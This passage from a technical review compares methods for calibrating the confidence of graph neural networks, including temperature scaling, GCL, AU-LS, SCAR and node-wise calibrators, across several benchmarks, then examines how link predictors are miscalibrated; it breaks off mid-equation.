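Huang refitted most of these methods on the same frozen networks, recording the number of fitted parameters on Cora and the fitting time on a single processor thread. Physics, the largest of the seven graphs compared, has 34,493 nodes.

| Method | Parameters on Cora | Seconds on Cora | Seconds on Physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
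| Ratio-binned scaling | 2 to 4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| ISTS | 12 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| GATS | 60 | 2.1 | 60.9 |
| WATS | 113 | 0.2 | 6.7 |
| CaGCN | 145 | 1.5 | 44.8 |
| HoTS, with its auxiliary GCN | 46,000 | 1.5 | 17.4 |
| GETS | 140,000 | 21.2 | 262.6 |

Having many parameters is riskier in some methods than in others. CaGCN and GETS fit all their parameters to the calibration labels, whereas HoTS fits its 46,000 weights to homophily targets and then fits only three numbers to whether the GNN's predictions are right. When Huang reduced Cora's calibration set to 14, 34 and 67 nodes, even ISTS, which has only 12 parameters and penalizes them, did no better than a single temperature. A single temperature, or a simple mixture based on one, is therefore advisable when there are fewer than about 100 calibration nodes.

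## Training methods that correct confidence

Training methods change the loss, the weight decay or the graph itself to bring the network's confidence closer to its accuracy, instead of adjusting its outputs afterward. They can address a cause of underconfidence directly, but they require retraining the network, often many times to find good settings, whereas fitting a temperature takes less than a second. Unlike temperature scaling, retraining also changes the predictions, so accuracy can fall. Users still need held-out labels to choose the strength of the correction.

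Training methods can change a network's accuracy as well as its confidence, so reports of their ECE should include accuracy too. Suppose a network has an average confidence of 65% and an accuracy of 80%. If retraining lowers its accuracy to 70% and leaves its confidence unchanged, the gap shrinks from 15 points to 5, even though the only change is that the network makes more errors.

### The graph calibration loss

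Min Wang, Hao Yang and Qing Cheng, who attributed underconfidence to shallow networks, proposed the graph calibration loss (GCL) for training in *GCL* (2022). It modifies the cross-entropy loss so that confident examples count for more. They show that this amounts to adding a term that lowers the entropy of the predictions, which makes the network more confident.

A simple loss of this kind is −ln p_y + β·H(p), where p_y is the probability of the true class, H is the entropy of the prediction and β sets the strength of the entropy term. With two classes, let t be the logit of the true class and p its probability. The cross-entropy pushes t upwards with a force of 1 − p, and the entropy term adds β·t·p·(1 − p). At β = 0.5, the total force rises only from 0.45 to 0.475 on a node with p = 0.55, but from 0.05 to 0.12 on a node with p = 0.95. On a training node that the network gets wrong, t is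 negative, so the entropy term pushes the network towards more confidence in the wrong class.

Even with unlimited data, this loss does not produce calibrated probabilities. If nodes of a certain kind belong to the first class 70% of the time, cross-entropy is lowest at a probability of 0.70. With β = 0.2, the minimum moves to about 0.74, which is overconfident. The method can therefore calibrate the model only by offsetting something else that lowers confidence, such as weight decay, and β has to match the size of that effect.

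In the paper that introduced GCL, the method had the best calibration of those compared on citation networks, and higher accuracy in almost all cases. Fang, Li and colleagues got less favourable results in an independent test, reported in *Improving GNN Calibration with Discriminative Ability*. They trained GCNs on 10% of the nodes of eight graphs, with 75 runs per graph, and searched for the best strength of the GCL term. The table gives ECEs in per cent.

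| Graph | No correction | GCL | Temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 6.1 | 6.3 | 3.9 |
| CiteSeer | 8.3 | 8.8 | 5.3 |
| PubMed | 4.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Computers | 3.1 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| Photo | 2.2 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Coauthor CS | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Coauthor Physics | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| CoraFull | 8.0 | 7.9 | 7.7 |

GCL lowered ECE on PubMed, Computers and Photo but changed it little on the other five graphs. Temperature scaling had lower ECE than GCL on seven of the eight. GCL kept accuracy within about 0.2 points of the uncorrected network's. The confidence-reward loss, a similar idea from Liu's team, carried more risk and lowered accuracy on Computers from 88.8% to 87.2%.

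Fang and colleagues suspect that these losses have so little effect because they act only on the training nodes, where the network's confidence is already close to 100%. On CiteSeer, they found that the GCN's confidence clustered near 100% on training nodes but not on test nodes.

They also argue that an entropy penalty puts more weight on low-confidence examples, and so raises the confidence of wrong predictions more than that of right ones. This contradicts the description in *GCL*, which their own formula supports. For two classes, the gradient of the entropy is proportional to ln(c/(1 − c)), where c is the confidence, and this factor grows with c whether the loss rewards or penalises entropy. The predicted damage did not appear in their experiments either. The AUROC, which here measures how well confidence separates right predictions from wrong ones, barely changed under GCL.

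### Label smoothing with a negative sign

Label smoothing is an older technique against overconfidence. It trains the network on softened labels instead of the usual 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Wang and colleagues extend it to underconfident networks in a method called adaptive unified label smoothing (AU-LS). With K classes and original labels y_k, the softened labels are

y_k(ε) = y_k(1 − ε) + ε/K

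where ε lies between −1 and 1. With seven classes and ε = 0.1, the true class gets a label of 0.914 and each of the others 0.014. At ε = −0.1, the true class gets 1.086 and the others −0.014. These labels still add up to 1, but they are no longer probabilities.

A negative ε raises confidence because the gradient for the true class never reaches zero. The gradient of the loss with respect to each class's logit is the predicted probability minus the smoothed label. With ε = 0.1, the true class's label is 0.914, so its gradient is zero once its probability reaches that value. Setting ε = −0.1 raises the label to 1.086, which no probability can reach, so the gradient's magnitude is always at least 0.086. The loss has no minimum and keeps falling as the probabilities of the other classes approach zero, so only weight decay or the end of training limits the logits.

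Wang and colleagues explain the same effect with a decomposition. Up to a constant and a scale factor, the loss equals

cross-entropy + (ε/(1 − ε)) × KL(u‖p)

where KL(u‖p) measures how far the predicted probabilities p are from the uniform distribution u. It is zero when all classes are equally likely, and it tracks the average distance between the highest logit and the others to within ln K. A positive ε penalises that distance and a negative ε rewards it.

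This loss does not detect which correction the network needs. The user has to train the network without smoothing, compare its confidence with its accuracy on labelled nodes, and then retrain it with a positive ε if it was overconfident or a negative ε if it was underconfident. The wrong sign makes the calibration error worse. Ordinary label smoothing, with a positive ε, did not improve the two-layer GCN in any of the 12 combinations of graph and label count that Wang and colleagues tried. A single ε also pushes confidence in the same direction on every training node, although a network can be overconfident on some nodes and underconfident on others.

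The "adaptive" part replaces ε with ε + γ/(1 + epoch), where γ has the opposite sign. The γ term fades during training, so the smoothing gets stronger, although Wang and colleagues say it gradually weakens as the network becomes better calibrated. With ε = −0.1 and γ = 0.05, the smoothing value is −0.075 at epoch 1, −0.095 at epoch 9 and close to −0.1 after that. The γ term still seems to matter in practice. On Cora with 20 labels per class, the two-layer GCN had an ECE of 7.2% without it and 3.6% with it, though γ is one more setting to tune.

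Wang and colleagues tuned ε and γ for the best performance on each graph and label count. On Cora with 20 labels per class, AU-LS reduced the GCN's ECE from 13.5% to 3.6%, compared with 4.0% for CaGCN and 4.9% for a single temperature. With two-layer networks, AU-LS had the lowest ECE in 23 of 24 settings, which covered four citation networks, three label counts, and both GCNs and GATs.

AU-LS also had the lowest ECE in most settings with three-layer networks, where Wang and colleagues found that temperature scaling often made calibration much worse. On CiteSeer with 20 labels per class, the fitted temperature raised the three-layer GCN's ECE from 6.7% to 19.9%. A temperature of 1 would have left the ECE unchanged, so such a large increase probably reflects a problem with the fitting more than a limit of temperature scaling. The comparison therefore makes AU-LS look better than it should.

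Huang and colleagues later ran AU-LS on the same four networks. The table compares the two sets of results, in per cent, for the two-layer GCN with 20 labels per class. All the accuracies are from Huang and colleagues.

| Graph | ECE, no correction | ECE, AU-LS (Wang and colleagues) | ECE, AU-LS (Huang and colleagues) | Accuracy, no correction | Accuracy, AU-LS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 13.5 | 3.6 | 4.3 | 81.5 | 79.6 |
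| CiteSeer | 12.5 | 4.4 | 6.7 | 71.7 | 65.7 |
| PubMed | 5.9 | 3.8 | 6.5 | 79.5 | 76.7 |
| CoraFull | 19.9 | 7.0 | 7.4 | 62.0 | 61.6 |

In the second set of results, AU-LS no longer beats CaGCN on Cora, and on PubMed it is worse than no correction. Wang and colleagues report that AU-LS improves accuracy, but Huang and colleagues found lower accuracy in 23 of 24 settings. AU-LS's results evidently depend a good deal on who tunes it. On CiteSeer, AU-LS lowers accuracy by six points, while temperature scaling matches its ECE (6.4%) without lowering accuracy.

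### Adjusting the final layer

Huang and colleagues leave the loss function alone and change the last layer, where they had shown that weight decay lowers confidence. Their method is called SCAR. It starts from their formula for the last layer's weight vectors, which also determines the logits of a test node. If h is the node's vector in the last layer, its logit for class i is

z_i = (1/λ) × (Σ over training nodes u of class i of (1 − p_i(u))·(h_u · h) − Σ over the other training nodes v of p_i(v)·(h_v · h))

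where λ is the weight decay of the last layer and p_i(u) is the probability the network gives node u for class i. The logit is high when the node resembles the training nodes of class i and not those of other classes. Huang and colleagues therefore treat the weight vector w_i as the centroid, or prototype, of class i. The formula suggests two ways to raise confidence: lower λ, which moves the centroids apart, or move each node closer to the centroid of its predicted class.

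The first adjustment happens in training, where SCAR uses a smaller weight decay in the last layer than elsewhere. The second comes afterwards and needs no further training. For a node with predicted class i, it replaces h with

(1 − α)·h + α·w_i

This changes the logit of the predicted class to (1 − α)·z_i + α·|w_i|². If |w_i|² is 50 and α is 0.002, the logit rises by about 0.1. Huang and colleagues state that the step never changes a prediction. That holds if the centroids have similar lengths, but if another class has a much longer centroid pointing in a similar direction, its logit could become higher than that of the predicted class. Such changes should be rare with values of α as small as theirs.

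Nodes that are not direct neighbours of a training node get a larger value, β, in place of α. Huang and colleagues justify this with a bound for GNNs without nonlinear functions, under which a node can lie further from the centroid of its class's training nodes when it receives less from them. In their tests on citation networks, tuning β reduced ECE more than tuning α. The rule could worsen calibration on other graphs. In the ISTS experiments on Computers and Photo, nodes three or more edges from any training label were overconfident, and SCAR would increase that overconfidence.

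Huang and colleagues compared SCAR with seven other methods, using 500 validation nodes, 1,000 test nodes and ten runs per setting. SCAR had the lowest ECE in 23 of the 24 settings, all except the GAT on PubMed with 20 labels per class. Its ECE was on average 16.9% lower than that of GETS, the most recent of the other methods, although many of the differences are smaller than the variation between runs. The table gives ECE and accuracy, in per cent, for the GCN with 20 labels per class.

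| Graph | Last-layer weight decay | α | β | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, SCAR | Accuracy, SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.002 | 4.9 | 3.4 | 82.0 |
| CiteSeer | 0.00045 | 0.00005 | 0.005 | 6.4 | 3.4 | 71.6 |
| PubMed | 0.0004 | 0.00000005 | 0.000005 | 5.4 | 3.8 | 79.6 |
| CoraFull | 0.000002 | 0.00003 | 0.0005 | 10.1 | 7.0 | 64.2 |

On PubMed, SCAR barely changes training. It lowers the last layer's weight decay by a fifth, and with β = 0.000005 the second adjustment would need a |w_i|² of 20,000 to move a logit by 0.1. Yet the ECE falls from 5.9% without correction to 3.8%. A more likely explanation for this drop is that the uncorrected networks were trained differently. Their ECEs are identical to those reported by Wang and colleagues, who used a larger weight decay. If the figures come from the same networks, SCAR's networks had a weight decay at least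 ten times smaller than the uncorrected networks in every layer, and at least 60 times smaller on CoraFull. Much of the gain could come from this difference. That would still support the view that weight decay causes underconfidence, but it would weaken the case for treating the last layer separately.

The same difference could explain the accuracy results. SCAR's accuracy was up to seven points higher than the uncorrected network's on CoraFull, where the gap in weight decay would be largest. On the other three graphs, SCAR's accuracy was sometimes slightly higher and sometimes slightly lower, by at most 0.5 points for the GCN.

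SCAR also works on other architectures. It cut GCNII's ECE on Cora from 35.5% to 9.8%, and GraphSAGE's on Chameleon, a low-homophily graph, from 13.3% to 6.7%. Its main drawback is the tuning it needs. Huang and colleagues used a different combination of weight decay, α and β for each graph, usually for each architecture, and sometimes for different label counts. They suggest a binary search for the weight decay, which requires retraining the network at each step.

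### Reweighting the edges

Data-centric graph calibration (DCGC) changes the graph instead of the network. *Calibrating Graph Neural Networks from a Data-centric Perspective* (2024), which introduced the method, argues that some miscalibration comes from the edges. DCGC gives larger weights to two kinds of edges. Decisive edges matter most to the predictions, and DCGC learns their weights by minimizing the prediction loss. Homophilic edges connect nodes of the same class. Since most true classes are unknown, DCGC gives more weight to edges whose two ends have similar predicted probabilities. If the network misclassifies two neighbours in the same way, this strengthens the edge between them and can make both errors more confident.

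The CSBM calculation suggests that reweighting edges could help a single temperature suit different nodes better. With two classes and ρ₀ = σ = 1, a node with four neighbours of its own class needs a temperature of 0.20, while a node with three neighbours of its own class and one from the other class needs 0.33. Halving the weight of the edge between classes lowers the second node's temperature to 0.27, closer to the first's. But the second node then needs more sharpening, so in this model reweighting alone would make an underconfident network more underconfident unless training also raised its logits. This is a good reason to combine reweighting with temperature scaling, as DCGC's developers recommend.

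They report an average relative improvement in ECE of 36.4% over eight datasets, with accuracy the same or slightly higher. Huang and colleagues added DCGC to GATS and got a much smaller improvement over GATS alone. ECE fell in 23 of 24 settings on the four citation networks, but by only about 5% on average. For the GCN on Cora with 20 labels per class, it fell from 3.96% to 3.91%.

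## Whether a temperature per node beats a single temperature

In most benchmarks, methods that give each node its own temperature have a lower ECE than methods that use a single temperature, but the difference is less than one percentage point on most graphs, and the best method varies between studies. Theoretical results are also inconclusive. Tae and colleagues prove that a rule based only on a node's logits is suboptimal when the best temperature varies with homophily. Bahi proves that a single temperature is optimal when a shift between graphs affects all nodes alike.

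### Two theorems with different premises

Tae and colleagues measure how much expected cross-entropy falls when each node's temperature depends on homophily as well as logits. When the best temperatures differ only slightly, this reduction is proportional to the variance of the best inverse temperature, 1/T, among nodes with the same logits.

Bahi assumes that every node has the same calibration slope κ, so a single temperature of 1/κ corrects every node. Bahi offers this as an explanation of why node-wise methods bring no additional benefit.

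The theorems are consistent. Bahi assumes that all nodes share one slope, in which case the variance in the other theorem is zero and so is the gain. If slopes differ, Bahi's theorem does not apply, and Bahi agrees that node-wise temperatures could then help.

Both theorems can hold on the same graph. In Bahi's random-graph model with a homophily of 0.8 and 20 neighbours per node, the share of same-class neighbours varies by chance, typically between 0.71 and 0.89. By Tae and colleagues' two-class formula, a node at 0.71 needs a temperature about 1.8 times as high as a node at 0.89. Someone who knew each node's share could therefore improve on a single temperature. Bahi's proof leaves this out because it assumes that only a node's logit is known. To beat a single temperature in practice, a node-wise method needs a signal that helps predict whether a node is classified correctly and that the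 logits do not already contain.

The assumption of one slope also fails when nodes have different numbers of neighbours. In Bahi's model, a node's slope is proportional to its number of neighbours if the network averages over them. If the network is calibrated for nodes with 20 neighbours, its predictions at 90% confidence are right 75% of the time for nodes with 10 neighbours and 99% of the time for nodes with 40. Neighbour counts vary more than this in real graphs. *GETS* (Zhuang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) shows that in PubMed, the most connected tenth of the nodes have between 13 and 172 links, while at least 40% of nodes have two (counting a node's link to itself).

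Bahi added strong noise to the features of a random half of the nodes, a case in which node-wise temperatures should help. An optional stage of STAC, Bahi's label-free method, then set a temperature for each node from structural signals. This barely improved how well confidence separated right predictions from wrong ones, and a version that used only the logits did about as well. Bahi did not run CaGCN, GATS or the other node-wise methods, so the argument against them relies on the theorem.

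### The benchmarks

Four benchmarks compare the main methods, and their designs differ in ways that matter later.

| Benchmark | Graphs | Networks | Training, calibration and test nodes (%) | Runs per setting | Bins for ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 8 | GCN, GAT | 10, 5, 85 | 75 | equal width |
| Zhuang and colleagues | 10 | GCN, GAT, GIN | 20, 10, 70 | 10 | 10, equally filled |
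| Tae and colleagues | 18 | GCN, GAT | 20, 10, 70 | 10 | 15, equal width |
| Huang | 7 | GCN, GAT | 10, 5, 85 | 15 | 15, equal width |

Hsu and colleagues introduced the 75-run design in 2022 along with GATS. It combines five random splits, three ways of dividing the labelled nodes and five initialisations. When Fang and colleagues reused the design for GCNs, GATS had a lower ECE than a single temperature on all eight graphs. The gap was largest on CoraFull (5.5% against 7.7%). On Cora, the ECE was 3.6% with GATS and 3.9% with a single temperature, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points across runs. CaGCN did worse than a single temperature on Cora, CiteSeer and Photo.

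Zhuang and colleagues report that GETS, their mixture of experts, cut ECE by 28.6% relative to CaGCN, 26.6% relative to GATS, and 28.1% relative to ensemble temperature scaling, which mixes temperature-scaled probabilities with uncorrected and uniform ones. Averaged over all 30 combinations of graph and network, ECE was 1.7% for GETS and 3.0% for a single temperature. About 44% of that difference comes from one graph, ogbn-arxiv, a citation network of 169,343 papers on which a single temperature hardly helped the GCN.

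Tae and colleagues ran the largest comparison, testing HoTS against eight other calibrators on 18 graphs. The table shows most of these calibrators. HTS ignores the graph and sets each node's temperature from the entropy of that node's prediction. The third column leaves out Texas, Cornell and Wisconsin, which have only 183 to 251 nodes each.

| Method | Mean ECE, 18 graphs (%) | Mean ECE, 15 graphs (%) | Average rank |
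|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 11.43 | 9.6 | – |
| Single temperature | 6.04 | 3.2 | 5.61 |
| HTS | 5.37 | 2.9 | 3.94 |
| CaGCN | 5.43 | 2.8 | 4.08 |
| GATS (without Reddit) | 5.79 | 3.1 | 4.38 |
| GETS | 6.32 | 3.7 | 7.22 |
| WATS | 7.11 | 3.6 | 6.42 |
| HoTS | 4.79 | 2.8 | 3.33 |

HoTS has the lowest mean ECE, but 73% of its improvement over a single temperature comes from the three small graphs. On the other 15 graphs, the improvement is 0.4 points, and HoTS, CaGCN and HTS have nearly the same mean ECE. HoTS has a higher ECE than a single temperature on CiteSeer, PubMed, Actor and Roman Empire.

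ECE is also unreliable on graphs this small. Texas has about 128 test nodes. If a perfectly calibrated model spread them evenly over ten bins, each bin would hold about 13 nodes, and chance alone would produce an ECE of roughly 10%. HoTS scored 15.4% there, so much of its remaining error may be noise. HoTS still does better on negative log-likelihood (NLL), which needs no bins. With a GCN, its NLL was between 1.40 and 1.51 on the three graphs, while that of WATS was between 1.86 and 2.03, worse than the 1.61 obtained by giving all five classes equal probability.

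Tae and colleagues repeated the comparison with four other networks on 17 of the graphs. The table gives mean ECEs in per cent.

| Network | Single temperature | CaGCN | GETS | WATS | HoTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCNII | 6.82 | 5.79 | 6.79 | 7.74 | 5.84 |
| GPR-GNN | 6.85 | 6.05 | 7.11 | 7.78 | 5.49 |
| GIN | 6.32 | 6.37 | 6.33 | 8.98 | 4.97 |
| GraphSAGE | 6.60 | 6.63 | 6.51 | 9.20 | 5.11 |

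The best node-wise method scored between 5.0% and 5.8%, about one point better than a single temperature. But WATS was worse than a single temperature on all four networks, and GETS was worse on two, though by only 0.01 points on GIN. These averages also include the three small graphs.

Huang's benchmark, the most recent, ranks the methods differently. It compares 12 calibrators on seven homophilic graphs by ECE, NLL and the Brier score, which is the sum of squared differences between the class probabilities and the outcome. Lower ranks are better.

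| Method | Rank by ECE | Rank by NLL | Rank by Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single temperature | 8.1 | 8.6 | 7.3 |
| HTS | 4.6 | 5.1 | 6.0 |
| CaGCN | 9.5 | 10.1 | 9.7 |
| GATS | 3.2 | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| GETS | 10.1 | 10.6 | 10.5 |
| WATS | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| HoTS | 6.6 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| ISTS | 3.6 | 2.9 | 3.4 |

Huang developed ISTS, Tae and colleagues developed HoTS, and Zhuang and colleagues developed GETS. Each method does best on most measures in its developers' benchmark. CaGCN and GETS rank below a single temperature on all three measures.

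### How much of the gain comes from the graph

HTS varies the temperature between nodes without using the graph, so node-wise temperatures could beat a single temperature even if neighbours carried no useful information.

Tae and colleagues cite the advantage of HoTS over methods that use only logits as direct evidence that homophily matters. Their ablation weakens this claim, since removing the homophily term raised the mean ECE of HoTS by only 0.04 points. This reduced version uses only entropy, as HTS does, but HTS fits a different formula and did 0.54 points worse, so the choice of formula mattered far more than homophily. The ablation does not refute their theorem, which concerns true homophily and cross-entropy, because HoTS estimates homophily from a limited number of labels.

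Huang found a larger benefit from using the graph. Relative to a single temperature, ISTS lowered NLL by 1.8% on average, while HTS, fitted by the same procedure, lowered it by 0.7%. ISTS beat HTS on all five splits in seven of 14 settings, mainly on Computers, Photo and PubMed, and HTS never beat ISTS consistently. On CiteSeer, no node-wise method gained much. In these experiments, the graph reduced NLL by about 1%, and the benefit depended on the dataset.

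### How many labels a node-wise method needs

Huang considers a single temperature the safer choice below about 100 calibration nodes. This threshold comes from refitting the calibrators on 10%, 25% and 50% of the calibration nodes in the three citation graphs, which left between 14 nodes (on Cora) and 492 (on PubMed). At 10%, ISTS had an NLL of 0.827, against 0.643 for a single temperature. At 25% the figures were 0.679 and 0.613, and at 50% they were nearly equal, at 0.604 and 0.607.

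The threshold is approximate, since the pooled figures combine graphs whose calibration sets differ sevenfold in size. It also may not apply to every method. HoTS beat a single temperature by the most on Texas, Cornell and Wisconsin, where Tae and colleagues had only 18 to 25 calibration nodes. HoTS fits only three temperature parameters and forces temperatures to rise with a node's confidence, which may protect it from overfitting. However, Huang also tested HoTS and found no advantage for it on small calibration sets from the citation graphs.

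### What ECE misses

A calibrator can reach an ECE of zero without separating right predictions from wrong ones. Suppose a network classifies 100 nodes and gets 70 right. One calibrator gives every node a confidence of 0.7. Another gives 50 nodes a confidence of 0.9, of which 45 are right, and the other 50 a confidence of 0.5, of which 25 are right. Both have an ECE of zero, but only the second helps someone choose which predictions to check by hand. AUROC measures this difference. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half, and it is 0.5 for the first calibrator and 0.74 for the second.

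Fang and colleagues found that some calibrators lower ECE while making this separation worse. With a GCN on Cora, CaGCN reduced ECE from 6.1% to 5.2%, but the AUROC fell from 83.9% to 83.0%. On CiteSeer, ECE fell from 8.3% to 6.5% and the AUROC from 76.0% to 75.5%. Both AUROC drops are smaller than one standard deviation across runs, and CaGCN raised the AUROC by about one point on PubMed and Computers. GATS changed the AUROC by less than half a point on every graph.

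Their explanation is that the inputs to these methods differ too little between right and wrong predictions. They built a calibrator called DC(GNN) around more informative signals. For one of these, they run the trained network with all edges removed and measure the probability it gives each neighbour of being in the node's predicted class. If most neighbours' own features point to a different class, the original prediction is more doubtful. DC(GNN) had a lower ECE than a single temperature and a higher AUROC than the uncorrected GCN on all eight graphs. On Coauthor CS, the AUROC rose from 88.9% to 91.2%.

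Giving the calibrator true homophily, which is not available in practice, raised the AUROC on Coauthor CS to 96.2%. On CoraFull, however, true homophily made calibration worse, with an ECE of 5.1% compared with 2.5% for the version that used only available signals.

Better separation has brought only a small practical gain so far. Tae and colleagues rejected the least confident 30% of predictions and measured accuracy on the rest. Averaged over 18 graphs, accuracy was 73.73% with a single temperature and 73.81% with HoTS.

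NLL and the Brier score reflect both calibration and separation, so they are better suited than ECE to comparing node-wise methods. But they also depend on the network's accuracy, so they are hard to compare between studies.

### Errors in groups of nodes

A low ECE for the whole graph can also hide errors in particular groups of nodes. In *Enhance GNNs with Reliable Confidence Estimation via Adversarial Calibration Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained GCNs on Cora and PubMed and corrected them with GATS. ECE fell on both graphs, but it rose among the 25% of PubMed nodes with the most neighbours. The network was underconfident overall, but its more confident predictions for these nodes were overconfident. All the calibrators they tried raised confidence there too, which made the error worse. This is the opposite of what Bahi's model implies for well-connected nodes, so the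 network must depart from the model there, perhaps because these nodes' neighbourhoods are less homophilic.

On Cora, ECE rose for the nodes of one class. This result is harder to interpret because it groups nodes by their true class, and even a calibrated model can look badly miscalibrated within a true class. If a calibrated two-class model gives 100 nodes a probability of 0.7 for the first class, it predicts that class for all of them. Its accuracy is then 100% on the nodes that belong to the class and 0% on the others, while its confidence is 70% on both. The PubMed result does not have this problem because it groups nodes by degree, which is known at prediction time.

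Wang and colleagues blame the cross-entropy loss, which they think raises confidence even where it is already too high. But cross-entropy is lowest at the true probabilities, so it would lower the confidence of an overconfident group if the calibrator could treat that group separately. More likely, the underconfident majority mostly determines the fit, and the calibrators cannot distinguish the overconfident exceptions.

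Their method, AdvCali, searches for the exceptions during fitting. One network sorts nodes into groups to make the calibration error within groups as large as possible, while the calibrator adjusts node temperatures to reduce that error and the cross-entropy. They report lower errors than earlier methods on eight datasets, both overall and within groups. The approach is risky when labels are scarce, because a search for the worst groups will also find groups that look bad by chance. In a group of 20 nodes whose confidence of 0.8 is correct, the measured accuracy has a standard deviation of about nine percentage points.

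GETS can also reduce the overall calibration error while making the error less even across degree groups. On ogbn-arxiv, it lowered the overall ECE from 9.9% to 1.9%, but the variance of the calibration error between degree groups more than doubled relative to no correction. On PubMed, it reduced this variance by 65%.

### Why the rankings change

Two studies disagree on whether GETS beats a single temperature for a GCN on ogbn-arxiv. Zhuang and colleagues report an ECE of 9.2% for a single temperature and 1.9% for GETS, while Tae and colleagues report 3.1% and 5.1%. Both used two layers, 256 hidden units and the same proportions of training, calibration and test nodes. But Tae and colleagues added batch normalisation, which rescales the values between layers. Their GCN had an ECE of only 3.1% before any correction, compared with 9.9% in the other study, so GETS had much less miscalibration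 to correct.

Tuning also favours the developers' own method. Zhuang and colleagues chose the width, dropout, learning rate and weight decay of GETS separately for each graph. They say they also tuned the other methods for best performance, but their appendix lists one fixed learning rate and no weight decay for all of them, and two attention heads for GATS, where Hsu and colleagues used eight. When Zhuang and colleagues replaced the GCNs inside GETS with GATs and kept the tuned settings, the ECE of GETS on CoraFull rose from 3.3% to 14.0%.

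Other differences come from the code. Huang rewrote GETS and HoTS for a different software library and did not use the official stopping rule for WATS. The change in stopping rule may be why WATS beat a single temperature in Huang's benchmark but not in Tae and colleagues', although the two benchmarks also used different graphs.

The choice of bins can also change how the methods rank. On Coauthor Physics, a GCN classifies about 95% of nodes correctly, and most of its predictions have very high confidence. With fifteen equal-width bins, every prediction above 0.933 falls in the same bin, where overconfident and underconfident predictions cancel out. Ten equally filled bins split these predictions up and can reveal errors in both directions.

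Huang's 15 runs per setting come from five random splits, and runs from the same split share their test nodes, so the runs are not 15 independent tests. If one method beats another on all five splits, a two-sided sign test gives a p-value of 2 × (1/2)^5 = 0.0625, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. The 75-run design also has only five splits.

Huang addressed some of these problems with a test on new graphs. Huang had revised ISTS after seeing its first test results, and this time froze the code, data splits and analysis before any run on CoraFull, DBLP (another citation network) and WikiCS (a graph of Wikipedia articles). Huang predicted that ISTS would have a lower NLL than a single temperature in at least four of the six settings, and it did in all six. The average reduction was 5.2%, or 2.2% without WikiCS, where the networks had trained poorly. By ECE, ISTS ranked 8.2 on average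 among 13 calibrators, behind a single temperature at 7.0.

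## Which way link predictors are miscalibrated

Several teams have measured whether node classifiers are overconfident or underconfident. For link predictors, nearly all the evidence on this question comes from a March 2024 preprint by Nascimento and colleagues. They summarise their result in two opposite ways, but their data support the claim that GNNs overestimate the probability of a link, which makes predicted links overconfident and predicted non-links underconfident.

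### The reliability diagrams

Nascimento and colleagues trained six kinds of network. The GCN, the GIN and Kipf and Welling's variational graph auto-encoder (VGAE) use the inner product of two node vectors as the logit. GraphSAGE and PEG multiply the two vectors entry by entry and pass the result through a learned linear layer. PEG also gives each node extra features for its position in the graph. SEAL extracts the subgraph around each candidate pair and scores it.

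The graphs include three citation networks, friendships on the streaming site Twitch, links between Wikipedia pages (Chameleon) and two networks of trust ratings between Bitcoin traders. VGAE and PEG also ran on a graph of drug interactions (ogbl-ddi) and one of research collaborations (ogbl-collab). The table gives the ECE in per cent before any correction, with pairs binned by link probability.

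| Graph | VGAE | GCN | GIN | GraphSAGE | PEG | SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 15.0 | 18.3 | 15.1 | 17.2 | 27.9 | 4.9 |
| CiteSeer | 14.0 | 16.8 | 15.7 | 14.5 | 28.4 | 4.2 |
| PubMed | 20.4 | 21.0 | 15.3 | 18.8 | 20.5 | 4.3 |
| Twitch | 16.3 | 16.1 | 17.9 | 16.8 | 7.9 | – |
| Chameleon | 7.5 | 27.0 | 20.6 | 6.0 | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Bitcoin-Alpha | 20.4 | 20.7 | 24.3 | 21.3 | 13.9 | 2.6 |
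| Bitcoin-OTC | 18.9 | 20.6 | 20.0 | 24.0 | 12.9 | 2.6 |
| ogbl-ddi | 10.0 | – | – | – | 9.0 | – |
| ogbl-collab | 7.3 | – | – | – | 4.7 | – |

On the first seven graphs, the ECE was above 10% in 31 of the 35 combinations that don't involve SEAL. SEAL's ECE stayed below 5% everywhere. Its design may explain this, but it also trained for only 50 epochs, while the other networks trained for 400 to 1,000.

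Nascimento and colleagues plotted the share of node pairs that are linked against the predicted link probability. They focused on VGAE, GraphSAGE and PEG on four graphs, the citation networks and Bitcoin-Alpha. In about 58% of combinations of model and graph, the curve lay below the diagonal, which means the model overestimated the probability of a link. About 25% of the curves were U-shaped. The paper does not describe the rest.

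Nascimento and colleagues present these percentages as shares of all the combinations they tried, but the numbers fit a set of 12 better, which is what three networks on four graphs would give. Seven of 12 is 58% and three of 12 is 25%, whereas no whole number out of 35 rounds to 58%. If the percentages do rest on 12 curves, seven show the main pattern and three show the U-shaped one. The appendix has diagrams for every network and graph, and the paper ranks the two patterns in the same order there, without giving counts.

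The most extreme case in the text is VGAE on PubMed. Fewer than 5% of the pairs it gave a link probability of about 60% were actually linked.

### Two opposite summaries

In the abstract, Nascimento and colleagues write that GNNs may be overconfident in negative predictions and underconfident in positive ones, and they repeat this without the "may" in the introduction's list of contributions. But in their analysis of the diagrams, they write the reverse, that GNNs are overconfident when they classify a pair as a link and underconfident otherwise. The caption of the main figure, the conclusion and the appendix match the analysis.

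On PubMed, fewer than 5% of the links predicted with confidence 0.6 are correct, so these predictions are heavily overconfident. The abstract would be right only if more than 60% were correct, so it does not match the curves.

If the share of links does not fall as the predicted probability rises, then in the same case fewer than 5% of the pairs at any probability below 60% are links. Predicted non-links with confidence between 50% and 95% are therefore underconfident. For example, a pair with a predicted link probability of 30% is a predicted non-link with 70% confidence, but such predictions are right more than 95% of the time.

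The calibration intercept gives the same answer. The logit of 0.6 is 0.41 and the logit of 0.05 is −2.94, so

a × 0.41 + b < −2.94

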